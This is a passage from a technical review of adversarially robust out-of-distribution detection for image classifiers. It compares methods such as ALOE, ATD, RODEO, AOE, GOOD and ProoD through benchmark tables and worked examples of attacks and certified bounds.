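The choice of ID data can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues also trained detectors on German traffic signs. Under a two-sided attack at 1/255, plain outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 0.961 over six OOD datasets, compared with 0.251 when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. ALOE raised the traffic-sign average to 0.990. Even a detector with no adversarial training can thus have a high AUROC under attack when the ID and OOD images are far apart.

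*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* makes the same criticism of ATD's original evaluation, which averaged over eight datasets including MNIST. ATD's average AUROC in that evaluation was 0.693 under a two-sided attack. If its AUROC on MNIST was about 0.95, as in the later test, the other seven datasets would average about 0.66. Including MNIST would then explain only a small part of the difference between 0.693 and 0.396, the later average without MNIST. The different test sets and the extra images used to train the original feature extractor probably explain more.

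### What attacked outliers add

TRADES trains without outliers but beat ALOE on every photographic dataset in the table, even under OOD-side attacks, which ALOE trains against directly. Under those attacks, the average AUROC on the photographic datasets was 0.634 for TRADES and 0.578 for ALOE. At first sight, this suggests that training on attacked outliers is useless or harmful.

But TRADES and ALOE also treat ID images differently, since only TRADES has a separate term for the clean image. If the TRADES loss gives better robustness, that gain could outweigh a real benefit from outliers.

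HALO gives a fairer comparison because its loss is essentially the TRADES loss with attacked outliers and a helper term added. Its two-sided AUROC averaged 0.618 over the six datasets, compared with 0.461 for TRADES. The helper term made only a small difference in HALO's ablation, so most of the gain probably comes from the outliers.

The 2022 re-test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues reports results for clean and attacked outliers separately. The table gives AUROCs averaged over their eight OOD datasets. All results use CIFAR-10 as the ID data and the softmax score, and the attacks are at 8/255.

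| Training | Clean | ID-side | OOD-side | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked ID images, no outliers | 0.735 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| Attacked ID images, clean outliers | 0.780 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.285 |
| Attacked ID images, attacked outliers (ALOE) | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| HAT, no outliers | 0.770 | 0.560 | 0.548 | 0.325 |

Adding clean outliers raised the two-sided AUROC by 0.111. Attacking those outliers raised it by only another 0.002, compared with a gain of 0.129 from attacking outliers in Chen and colleagues' test at 1/255. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, attacking the outliers lowered the two-sided AUROC from 0.157 to 0.127.

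ALOE's AUROC against ID-side attacks rose from 0.544 to 0.664. This is surprising, because the two versions attack the ID images in the same way. The gain probably comes from ALOE's higher clean AUROC, which means an attack has to lower the AUROC further to reach the same level. Against OOD-side attacks, where attacked outliers should help most, the gain was only 0.011.

HAT, trained without any outliers, did better than ALOE under two-sided attacks. In both re-tests, a better loss on the ID images helped more than adding outliers to a weaker loss. Neither re-test compares clean and attacked outliers within the TRADES or HALO loss, so it remains uncertain how much attacking outliers at 8/255 helps the stronger methods.

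The benefit of ATD's generator is uncertain for a similar reason. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' ablation changes the feature extractor and the attacks but doesn't include a version with real outliers alone. In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison, ATD led ALOE on photographs by only about 0.05, and ATD's feature extractor could explain that lead.

### Three collections of scenes

Test sets with similar content can also give very different results. LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all contain photographs of scenes. The paper that introduced AROS tested ALOE and ATD on all three, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a two-sided attack of 1,000 steps at 8/255.

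| Test outliers | ALOE, clean | ALOE, two-sided | ATD, clean | ATD, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 0.987 | 0.507 | 0.960 | 0.681 |
| iSUN | 0.983 | 0.495 | 0.948 | 0.659 |
| Places365 | 0.851 | 0.219 | 0.925 | 0.598 |
| SVHN | 0.835 | 0.266 | 0.879 | 0.390 |

ALOE's AUROC under attack was more than twice as high on LSUN as on Places365, but its clean AUROC was already much higher on LSUN. The way the images were reduced to CIFAR size may partly explain the gap. ATOM's results also differed widely between the two versions of LSUN.

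Results on one scene dataset therefore don't reliably predict results on scenes in general. ATD was more consistent across the three, but its score on Places365 depends heavily on who trained it. It scored 0.598 in this test, compared with 0.388 in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' main comparison and 0.517 with their extra data.

The AROS paper also reports results with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, but its figures for ALOE and ATD on LSUN and iSUN are identical to those for CIFAR-10, both clean and under attack. Different networks would not produce the same eight figures, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The CIFAR-100 set is more doubtful because it is far above both detectors' other results with CIFAR-100 as the ID data.

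Scores were much lower in the remaining CIFAR-100 results. ALOE's two-sided AUROC was 0.124 on Places365 and 0.181 on SVHN, while ATD's was 0.400 and 0.276. With ImageNet as the ID data and a smaller budget of 4/255, both scored between 0.11 and 0.22 on all five test sets. These detectors became less robust on unseen outliers as the ID data became more varied.

### New classes in a familiar style

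MNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in almost every visible respect. Under semantic shift, the images keep much the same style and only their classes are new, as with the near-OOD pair CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

In an even purer test, the AROS paper splits the classes of one dataset at random, using 60% as ID data and 40% as OOD data, and averages the results over ten trials. The table includes both kinds of test. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and ADNI contains medical images. The budget was 8/255 for low-resolution images and 4/255 for high-resolution ones.

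| ID and OOD classes | ALOE, clean | ALOE, two-sided | ATD, clean | ATD, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.788 | 0.161 | 0.820 | 0.371 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.436 | 0.013 | 0.575 | 0.121 |
| MNIST, split | 0.795 | 0.373 | 0.687 | 0.565 |
| Fashion-MNIST, split | 0.726 | 0.285 | 0.596 | 0.421 |
| CIFAR-10, split | 0.524 | 0.256 | 0.490 | 0.324 |
| CIFAR-100, split | 0.498 | 0.182 | 0.505 | 0.361 |
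| Imagenette, split | 0.617 | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.284 |
| ADNI, split | 0.640 | 0.110 | 0.683 | 0.339 |

On the CIFAR splits, both detectors were close to guessing even before an attack, so their low AUROCs under attack don't show that robustness failed to transfer. Clean detection is possible on the CIFAR-10 split, where CSI, a detector with no adversarial training, had an AUROC of 0.914, though the attack reduced it to 0.006.

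ATD's scores on digits differ widely between the two kinds of shift. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it scored 0.955 on attacked MNIST images in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test. When some digits were ID and the others OOD, it scored 0.565. The networks came from different groups, but the size of the gap suggests that ATD is much better at telling digits from photographs than at recognising an unfamiliar digit.

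Results on a near-OOD pair also depend on which dataset is the ID data. With CIFAR-100 as ID, ALOE's clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.436, so it tended to rate CIFAR-10 images as more ID than CIFAR-100 images. In a separate test on the same pair, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured ATD at 0.570 on clean images and 0.234 under attack. HALO, using the softmax score, reached 0.678 on clean images but only 0.247 under attack, where its advantage over ATD almost disappeared.

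One probable cause is that adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate. Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar classes, and they added HALO's helper term partly for this reason.

Training outliers from another dataset may not help with this. A detector that flags images by their style and one that flags them by the object they show could both flag every training outlier, so training would not favor the object-based one. On new classes in the familiar style, the object-based detector would flag every image, while the style-based one would flag none. The divergence would then be at least 1 and ALOE's bound at least 0.5, which is no better than the error of a detector that flags every image.

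## RODEO and the choice of training outliers

Training outliers from another dataset can teach a detector to recognise an unfamiliar style instead of an unfamiliar object. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) try to prevent this by generating outliers from the ID images. They also gave the same detector the same adversarial training with six other kinds of outlier, which shows how much the choice of outliers matters. RODEO's outliers made the detector much more robust on handwritten digits and medical scans, but on ordinary photographs a fixed set of ImageNet pictures worked about as well. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, RODEO was hardly more robust than ATD on near-OOD images.

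### Why outliers should be near, diverse and distinct

Mirzaei and colleagues first replaced the TinyImageNet outliers in ALOE and ATD with SVHN, MNIST or Gaussian noise. Both detectors became worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack. The researchers propose that useful training outliers are varied and close to the in-distribution data, but conceptually different from it.

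A simple model illustrates the effect of distance. ID points follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 around the origin. Training outliers have the same spread around a point at distance s, and test outliers around a point at distance r, in a direction that differs by an angle θ. The best detector for the training data puts a flat boundary halfway between the ID points and the training outliers. Under an L2 attack of size ε, its errors are

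share of ID points flagged = 1 − Φ(s/2 − ε)

share of test outliers accepted = 1 − Φ(r · cos θ − s/2 − ε)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose r = 4, θ = 0 and ε = 0.5. If s is also 4, both error rates are about 7%. If s is 6, the boundary moves outwards and the detector accepts 31% of the attacked test outliers. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, for small attacks, the total error keeps rising as the training outliers move out beyond the test outliers. Their theorem doesn't cover training outliers that are too close, but under the formula they also increase the total error. With s = 2, the detector flags 31% of attacked ID points.

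The argument for diversity uses very tight clusters and no attack. If all the training outliers lie in one direction, the detector accepts every test outlier on the opposite side, so its error is 50% even if it makes no mistakes on ID points. If the training outliers cover a whole sphere around the ID data, the best boundary is a smaller sphere, which catches test outliers in every direction.

### From class names to training images

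RODEO needs the names of the ID classes as well as the images. It then works as follows:

1. **Choose a label.** Word2Vec, a model that places related words close together, finds the 1,000 words nearest to a class name. For example, "screw" leads to "nail". CLIP, a model that compares text with images, removes words too close in meaning to the ID classes. Fixed phrases such as "a photo of a broken screw" add damaged versions of the same object.
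2. **Add noise to an ID image.** The amount is random, up to 60% of the way to pure noise. Less noise preserves more of the original image, so varying the amount makes the outliers more diverse.
3. **Remove the noise with guidance.** A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps, reconstructs the picture. At each step, CLIP's gradient moves the picture towards the chosen label.
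4. **Filter the result.** RODEO discards the picture if CLIP still matches it too closely to the original ID class.

RODEO's detector, like ATOM's, has an extra class for outliers, but it is trained on attacked versions of both the ID images and the generated outliers. The attacks have an L∞ budget of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. RODEO needs no separate outlier dataset, but it still depends on a large amount of outside data because its generator was trained on 67 million images.

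### Density and coverage

Density and coverage measure how closely generated images match a set of real ones. A pre-trained network first turns N ID images and M generated images into features. Each ID image then gets a ball that extends to its k-th nearest ID neighbour:

density = (number of times a generated image falls inside an ID image's ball) / (k · M)

coverage = (number of ID images whose ball contains at least one generated image) / N

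Suppose there are four ID images and three generated ones, with k = 2. One generated image falls inside the balls of ID images A, B and C, another only inside A's, and the third inside none. Density is 4/6, or 0.67, and coverage is 3/4, or 0.75.

Mirzaei and colleagues combine both with the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is larger when two sets of images have less similar features:

FDC = ln(1 + 10,000 · density · coverage / FID)

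RODEO's CIFAR-10 outliers have a density of 0.87, a coverage of 0.64 and an FID of 145, which give an FDC of 3.67. RODEO interprets a high FDC as a sign that the outliers are diverse and close to the in-distribution data.

But FDC doesn't measure whether the outliers are conceptually distinct from the ID images. Exact copies of the ID images would be useless as outliers, yet their full coverage and FID of zero would make FDC infinite. FDC is also an unreliable guide to robustness. On CIFAR-10, blending ImageNet photographs with ID images gave a slightly higher FDC than using the photographs unblended (3.34 against 3.21), but less than half the AUROC under attack.

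### Seven sources of outliers

To compare outlier sources, Mirzaei and colleagues treated one class of a dataset as ID and the rest as OOD, repeated this for every class and averaged the results. They used a two-sided PGD attack with 1,000 steps and the same perturbation budgets as in training. The test therefore measures robustness to new outliers but not to new kinds of attack.

Three of the alternatives use image generators. FITYMI takes images from a diffusion model whose training stopped early, GOE samples unlikely images from a generative adversarial network, and Dream-OOD uses text and image features to generate unlikely images. The table gives clean AUROC followed by AUROC under attack. MVTec-AD contains images of industrial products with and without defects, Head-CT contains brain scans, and Covid19 contains chest X-rays.

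| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | MVTec-AD | Head-CT | Covid19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.644 / 0.152 | 0.601 / 0.116 | 0.419 / 0.000 | 0.590 / 0.005 | 0.407 / 0.000 |
| ImageNet | 0.873 / 0.693 | 0.900 / 0.428 | 0.646 / 0.000 | 0.618 / 0.013 | 0.627 / 0.234 |
| ImageNet blended with ID images | 0.594 / 0.308 | 0.596 / 0.017 | 0.585 / 0.005 | 0.544 / 0.206 | 0.692 / 0.502 |
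| FITYMI | 0.295 / 0.155 | 0.760 / 0.511 | 0.435 / 0.072 | 0.637 / 0.069 | 0.427 / 0.124 |
| GOE | 0.674 / 0.380 | 0.803 / 0.583 | 0.628 / 0.180 | 0.715 / 0.014 | 0.396 / 0.137 |
| Dream-OOD | 0.582 / 0.247 | 0.805 / 0.514 | 0.550 / 0.127 | 0.699 / 0.012 | 0.441 / 0.001 |
| RODEO | 0.874 / 0.702 | 0.994 / 0.946 | 0.615 / 0.149 | 0.873 / 0.686 | 0.796 / 0.583 |

On CIFAR-10, RODEO's lead over plain ImageNet photographs was only 0.009 under attack. On CIFAR-100, the ImageNet photographs scored slightly higher, at 0.645 against RODEO's 0.613. Both CIFAR datasets contain ordinary photographs, so a broad collection like ImageNet already supplies varied outliers close to the ID data.

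RODEO's main advantage is on images unlike ImageNet photographs. A detector trained with photographs as outliers can separate them from brain scans without learning what a healthy scan looks like. ATOM's outlier mining would not solve this, because it can only select images already in the pool. Mismatched outliers can also limit detection in tests without adversarial perturbations. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), training a CIFAR-10 classifier on TIN597 outliers improved detection on most test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST.

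MVTec-AD is the exception. RODEO's clean AUROC there was only 0.615 and its coverage 0.09, even though its phrases about broken and scratched objects seem well suited to product defects. Under attack, it scored below both GOE and PrincipaLS, a detector trained without outliers, which reached 0.240. Because RODEO's clean detection was already so weak, its low score under attack doesn't show a failure of transfer.

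Good outliers did not make a detector robust without adversarial training. Replacing adversarial training with ordinary training on the same generated images raised clean AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.874 to 0.931, but lowered AUROC under attack from 0.702 to 0.000. AUROC under attack was also zero on the other five datasets in this comparison.

### Gains on near-OOD and far-OOD images

Tests with whole datasets as outliers show where RODEO improves on ATD, an earlier detector. The table gives Mirzaei and colleagues' AUROCs for both under a two-sided attack at 8/255.

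| Test outliers | ATD, CIFAR-10 as ID | RODEO, CIFAR-10 as ID | ATD, CIFAR-100 as ID | RODEO, CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 0.681 | 0.851 | 0.477 | 0.831 |
| iSUN | 0.659 | 0.787 | 0.456 | 0.756 |
| Places365 | 0.598 | 0.702 | 0.400 | 0.666 |
| MNIST | 0.893 | 0.831 | 0.846 | 0.960 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.461 | 0.463 | 0.243 | 0.373 |
| The other CIFAR dataset | 0.371 | 0.378 | 0.121 | 0.290 |

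With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, RODEO's AUROC gains over ATD were large on the three scene collections but less than 0.01 on TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, RODEO did better than ATD on all six test sets, but its AUROC on the near-OOD sets stayed well below 0.5. These gains can't all be due to the outliers, because the two methods also differ in design and training objective.

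The published averages understate RODEO's lead on CIFAR-10. Mirzaei and colleagues report 0.695 for RODEO and 0.684 for ATD, but ATD's figure leaves out the difficult CIFAR-100 test. Over the same nine datasets as RODEO, ATD averages 0.649.

The re-test in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* adds little independent evidence. With CIFAR-10 as ID, its results for RODEO on LSUN, Places365, iSUN and CIFAR-100 are identical to the originals, and the two papers share a first author. The later paper attributes RODEO's high reported robustness partly to the inclusion of MNIST, but removing MNIST lowers RODEO's nine-dataset average only from 0.695 to 0.678, and the scene collections raise that average more than MNIST does.

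The re-test adds some new datasets. On SVHN, RODEO's AUROC under attack was 0.382, slightly below ATD's 0.390. With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and perturbations of up to 4/255, RODEO beat ATD on all five outlier datasets, but its average AUROC was only 0.173, compared with 0.153 for ATD and 0.170 for ALOE.

When the ID and OOD classes came from the same dataset, RODEO outperformed ATD under attack on CIFAR-10 (0.627 against 0.324) and MNIST (0.850 against 0.565), but not on CIFAR-100 (0.353 against 0.361). Its benefits are therefore not limited to far-OOD images.

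Part of this gain may come from training on the same kinds of object that appear in the test. If "cat" is an ID class, the label search will probably suggest "dog", which may be one of the classes held back for testing. The filters remove words too close to ID classes, but not the names of test classes. Such overlap would reduce the divergence in ALOE's bound, but it would also make the test less informative about unanticipated outliers. The number of ID classes probably matters too, because it is easier to draw a boundary around a single class or a small group than around all ten.

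Two other papers identify the same difficulty with near-OOD images. *BootOOD* (2025) argues that even carefully chosen outlier datasets may not match the fine distinctions between ID and near-OOD classes. In *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) find that synthetic outliers are often too far from the ID data. Their generator also starts from ID images, but it controls changes to the object separately from changes to the rest of the picture.

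RODEO's outliers did not clearly improve transfer to image corruptions. In the re-test, which corrupted both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, RODEO's AUROC averaged 0.710 over 15 corruptions, compared with 0.737 for ATD and 0.725 for VOS, which has no adversarial training. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, all three scored between 0.55 and 0.56. Training outliers can also make the classifier less accurate on altered ID images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that ordinary outlier exposure lowered this accuracy by more than 10%.

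### Lowering the energy of synthetic outliers

A cheaper approach is to generate ordinary synthetic outliers and make them harder with a single attack step. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, call this adversarial outlier exposure (AOE). Their attack targets the energy of an image x, which serves as the OOD score:

E(x) = −log( sum over classes of exp(the classifier's raw output for that class) )

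Large raw outputs give low energy, which marks an image as ID. AOE changes each training outlier to

x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇E(x))

and then trains the classifier to be undecided about x̂, as in ordinary outlier exposure. The training outliers are about 10,000 images from a generative adversarial network trained only on ID data. Botschen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing classifier for ten epochs with ε = 0.5 and left the ID images unperturbed, because attacking them made performance much worse.

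On clean images, AOE had a higher average AUROC over eight OOD datasets than ordinary outlier exposure on the same synthetic images. The average rose from 0.938 to 0.968 with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and from 0.844 to 0.937 with CIFAR-100. Adding Gaussian noise to the outliers gave 0.966 and 0.911, so random noise accounts for much of this improvement. Training with PGD instead of a single step worsened detection.

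Botschen and colleagues tested robustness by attacking only OOD images, again with a single step. The attack made the classifier more confident by increasing the outlier-exposure loss, instead of lowering the energy score directly. AOE remained more robust than ordinary outlier exposure at every budget up to 1.0 and stayed above chance. Ordinary outlier exposure fell below chance on some datasets at budgets above 0.75.

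These results show some transfer from one attack objective to another, but they probably overstate AOE's robustness. Botschen and colleagues don't state the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 1.0 lets an attacker turn any outlier into an ID image, and no detector could stay above chance against a thorough attack. On any scale, a single-step attack can miss damaging perturbations that PGD would find, especially at a large budget.

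AOE's synthetic outliers come from GOE, which Mirzaei and colleagues tested under a much stronger attack, with 1,000 steps and two-sided perturbations. In their one-class test on CIFAR-10, adversarial training with GOE outliers reached an AUROC of only 0.380. The detectors and tasks differ, so this figure doesn't predict AOE's result. A PGD attack on AOE's own energy score would test its robustness more reliably.

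## GOOD and what a certificate covers

All the AUROCs under attack so far depend on the attack used, and a better attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proven limit on how far any perturbation within a stated radius (the budget) can move a detector's score, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has tried. GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) trains a classifier on outliers to make such limits tight. But each proof covers only one norm, one radius and one image. On new outlier datasets, GOOD's guarantees range from nearly perfect to almost worthless.

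### Interval bound propagation

GOOD computes its limits with interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a range of values through the network instead of a single image. Suppose a network's first layer computes y = 2a − b from two pixel values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and an attacker can change each by up to ε = 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. y is largest when a is largest and b is smallest, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. Its smallest possible value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

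In general, IBP computes a layer's upper bound by multiplying positive weights by the upper bounds of their inputs and negative weights by the lower bounds. For the lower bound, it does the reverse. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, preserves order, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range. The range from 0.5 to 1.1 then becomes an input to the next layer.

These bounds are always valid but can be loose. Suppose the first layer also computes y′ = a + b, which lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and the next layer computes y − y′. IBP gives a range from 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 to 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. But the upper bound combines the largest y, which requires a = 0.6, with the smallest y′, which requires a = 0.4, and a can't have both values at once. Since y − y′ = a − 2b, the true range is only −0.2 to 0.4.

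The excess grows from layer to layer, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks. IBP is also of little use on networks not trained for it. When Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) applied it to ordinary, outlier-exposed and ACET-trained networks in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, the average upper bound on confidence was 100% for every outlier dataset.

### From bounds to a training loss

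Suppose y and y′ are the network's final outputs for two classes. The probability of the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−(y − y′))), so only their difference matters. GOOD subtracts one class's last-layer weights from the other's before applying the bounds, which gives y − y′ the tighter range of −0.2 to 0.4 in this example. The first class can then have a probability of at most 0.60 and the second at most 0.55, so no perturbation within the radius can make the classifier more than 60% confident.

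With more classes, GOOD computes an upper bound D(k, l) on the output for class k minus the output for class l, for every pair. The limit is

confidence ≤ max over classes k of 1 / ( sum over classes l of exp(−D(k, l)) )

For training, it uses a simpler loss based on the largest of these differences, M:

average over ID images of CE(f(x), y) + κ · average over training outliers of log(1 + M²/2)

In the example, M is 0.4 and the outlier term is log 1.08, or 0.077. The term is zero only if all the outputs are provably equal throughout the radius. The logarithm limits the effect of the huge bounds early in training. Even so, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to raise κ and ε gradually, because otherwise the network could collapse to uniform predictions on every image.

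The bound replaces the attack in ACET's loss, so training uses no PGD. As in ACET, ID images are left unperturbed during training, and the certificate covers only attacks on OOD images.

For CIFAR-10, applying this loss to all outliers also lowered confidence on ID images, because the outliers came from Tiny Images, like ATOM's, and included some CIFAR-10 classes. The GOOD100 variant applies the worst-case loss to all outliers. GOOD80 applies it only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest bounds and treats the rest as clean.

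### Guaranteed and attacked AUROC

The guaranteed AUROC compares the confidence on each clean ID image with the upper bound for each OOD image. Suppose three ID images have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and three OOD images have upper bounds of 0.85, 0.50 and 0.30. The ID confidence exceeds the OOD upper bound in six of the nine pairs, so the guaranteed AUROC is 6/9. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this figure and the AUROC under the best known attack.

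For each dataset, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained ACET and GOOD on the same outliers at the same L∞ radius. The radius is about 77 out of 255 colour steps for MNIST, 8 for SVHN and 2.6 for CIFAR-10. ACET's guaranteed AUROC is zero in every case because interval bound propagation (IBP) gives no useful bound, so the zero does not show that an attack succeeds.

| ID data, training radius | Test outliers | ACET, clean / attacked | GOOD100, clean / attacked / guaranteed |
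|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 / 0.984 | 1.000 / 0.965 / 0.780 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Handwritten letters | 0.959 / 0.615 | 0.990 / 0.538 / 0.033 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10 | >0.99 / 0.993 | 1.000 / 0.999 / 0.994 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Uniform noise | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 / 1.000 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.996 / 0.977 / 0.973 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 1.000 / 0.995 | 0.997 / 0.984 / 0.981 |
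| SVHN, 0.03 | LSUN classrooms | >0.99 / 0.998 | 0.999 / 0.992 / 0.989 |
| SVHN, 0.03 | Uniform noise | 0.999 / 0.963 | 1.000 / 0.999 / 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 0.907 / 0.745 | 0.700 / 0.547 / 0.542 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | SVHN | 0.966 / 0.880 | 0.755 / 0.589 / 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | LSUN classrooms | 0.983 / 0.912 | 0.752 / 0.615 / 0.610 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Uniform noise | 0.997 / 0.989 | 0.995 / 0.992 / 0.990 |

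With SVHN as the ID data, GOOD100 provably separates house numbers from photographs almost perfectly, and it classifies 96.3% of house numbers correctly, slightly better than an ordinary network. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, GOOD100's guarantees on photographs are only a little better than guessing, and its clean AUROC on CIFAR-100 is much lower than an ordinary network's (0.700 compared with 0.843). GOOD80 recovers the clean performance (0.856), but its guaranteed AUROC is 0.423.

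### Nothing ensures a low bound on new outliers

IBP can compute a bound for any image, including one from an unanticipated source. For example, it guarantees that no perturbation of at most 0.01 to a particular CIFAR-100 image of a chimpanzee can make GOOD80 give any CIFAR-10 class a probability above 22.7%. But training minimizes the bounds only around the training outliers, so only testing can show whether they are also low around other images.

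The guarantee can fail badly on handwritten characters. GOOD100 trained on MNIST has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.977 on held-out Tiny Images, which come from the same collection as its training outliers. Its guaranteed AUROC is 0.033 on letters and 0.018 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network's average confidence on clean letters is 27%, but the average upper bound on its confidence under perturbation is 99%.

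The detector may be less vulnerable than these bounds imply, since the best attack on letters lowered AUROC only to 0.538. The true worst case could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538. Some letters also look just like digits, so no detector should flag every letter.

With SVHN as the ID data, the guarantee is weakest on smooth noise, which consists of random patterns blurred into soft patches. The guaranteed AUROC there is 0.735, compared with at least 0.968 on the photographic datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest this is because house numbers are similarly smooth. A certificate therefore doesn't remove the problem behind ALOE's divergence, because the strength of its guarantee on new outliers still depends on how closely they resemble the training outliers.

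### Radii larger than the training radius

IBP can also compute a bound at a radius not used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both detectors at larger radii without retraining them.

| ID data, training → test radius | Test outliers | ACET, attacked | GOOD100, attacked | GOOD100, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 → 0.4 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.913 | 0.920 | 0.488 |
| MNIST, 0.3 → 0.4 | CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.982 | 0.759 |
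| SVHN, 0.03 → 0.06 | CIFAR-100 | 0.904 | 0.917 | 0.806 |
| SVHN, 0.03 → 0.06 | Uniform noise | 0.586 | 0.998 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 → 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 0.345 | 0.479 | 0.465 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 → 0.03 | SVHN | 0.491 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 → 0.03 | LSUN classrooms | 0.477 | 0.538 | 0.522 |

ATD, HALO and ALOE lack this kind of test. For ACET, the result depends on the ID data. With SVHN as the ID data, doubling the radius lowered ACET's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.994 to 0.904, so most of its robustness transferred. With CIFAR-10, tripling the radius lowered it from 0.745 to 0.345, which is far above the 0.004 of plain outlier exposure but worse than guessing.

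GOOD100 lost much less, falling from 0.547 to 0.479 on the same pair, and overtook ACET. It behaves like the steady detector in the earlier invented example. The larger radius of 0.03 is still modest, just under the 8/255 at which ATD and HALO train. No CIFAR-10 detector in the experiment was trained at 0.03, so we can't tell from it how much robustness direct training would have added.

### Vanishing gradients

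The AUROCs under attack in both tables are only as reliable as the attacks, and detectors trained on outliers are unusually hard to attack well. Such training makes confidence nearly constant around outliers, so PGD has little gradient to follow. If every ReLU in one layer outputs zero, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't move.

Suppose a detector's confidence depends on one pixel value u and equals 0.1 + 8 · max(0, u − 0.8). An outlier has u = 0.5, and the attacker can change it by up to 0.4. The confidence would be 0.9 at u = 0.9, but the slope is zero at u = 0.5, so PGD starting there leaves the confidence at 0.1. A random start between 0.1 and 0.9 has a one-in-eight chance of landing above 0.8, where the slope leads upwards. Five random starts all miss this region about half the time.

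Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that weak detectors can look robust unless the attack uses carefully chosen starting points and several restarts. On MNIST, a random start as large as the full radius often landed in a flat region, so they began within 0.01 of the original image. They also started from versions with increased contrast and from the best perturbations found against other detectors. Without the perturbations from other detectors, one method similar to outlier exposure appeared much more robust than it was. They say some of their own AUROCs under attack may still be too high.

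A later paper supports the warning. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, combined several versions of PGD with Square Attack, which needs no gradients. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and a radius of 0.01, their retrained ACET had an AUROC of 0.040 under attack, compared with 0.745 in the earlier paper. The drop can't be attributed to the attack alone, because the network, training code and training outliers also differed, and ACET's training sometimes produced almost no robustness.

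ATOM reached 0.217 in the same test. The ATOM and ACET networks that Chen and colleagues trained themselves did even worse than the retrained ones, so a weak original attack is a more likely explanation for ATOM's poor results in later re-tests. Their longer attack doesn't rule this out, because extra steps don't help where the gradient is zero.

### Later methods and their claims

Three later methods build on certificates or on smoothing, which combines a detector's outputs over noisy copies of an image. ProoD, by Meinke and colleagues, keeps GOOD's interval bounds but applies them to a separate network. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, which adds an L2 bound. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026)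 introduces ROSS, which uses noisy copies without proving a bound.

| Method | Norm | Radius | Side covered | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | L∞ | 0.01 to 0.3 in training | OOD | Proven |
| ProoD | L∞ | 0.01 in training | OOD | Proven |
| DISTRO, discriminator | L∞ | Set in training | OOD | Proven |
| DISTRO, smoothing bound | L2 | Differs between images | OOD | Proven for the smoothed classifier, with sampling error in practice |
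| ROSS | L∞ | 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in tests | ID and OOD, attacked separately | Empirical |

An L∞ certificate at 0.01 covers L2 perturbations only up to a length of 0.01.

### ProoD's separate discriminator

GOOD's bounds restrict the whole classifier to a shallow design. ProoD avoids this by combining an ordinary classifier with a small discriminator that estimates the probability q(x) that an image is ID. Its output for class y is

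q(x) · (the classifier's probability for y) + (1 − q(x)) / K

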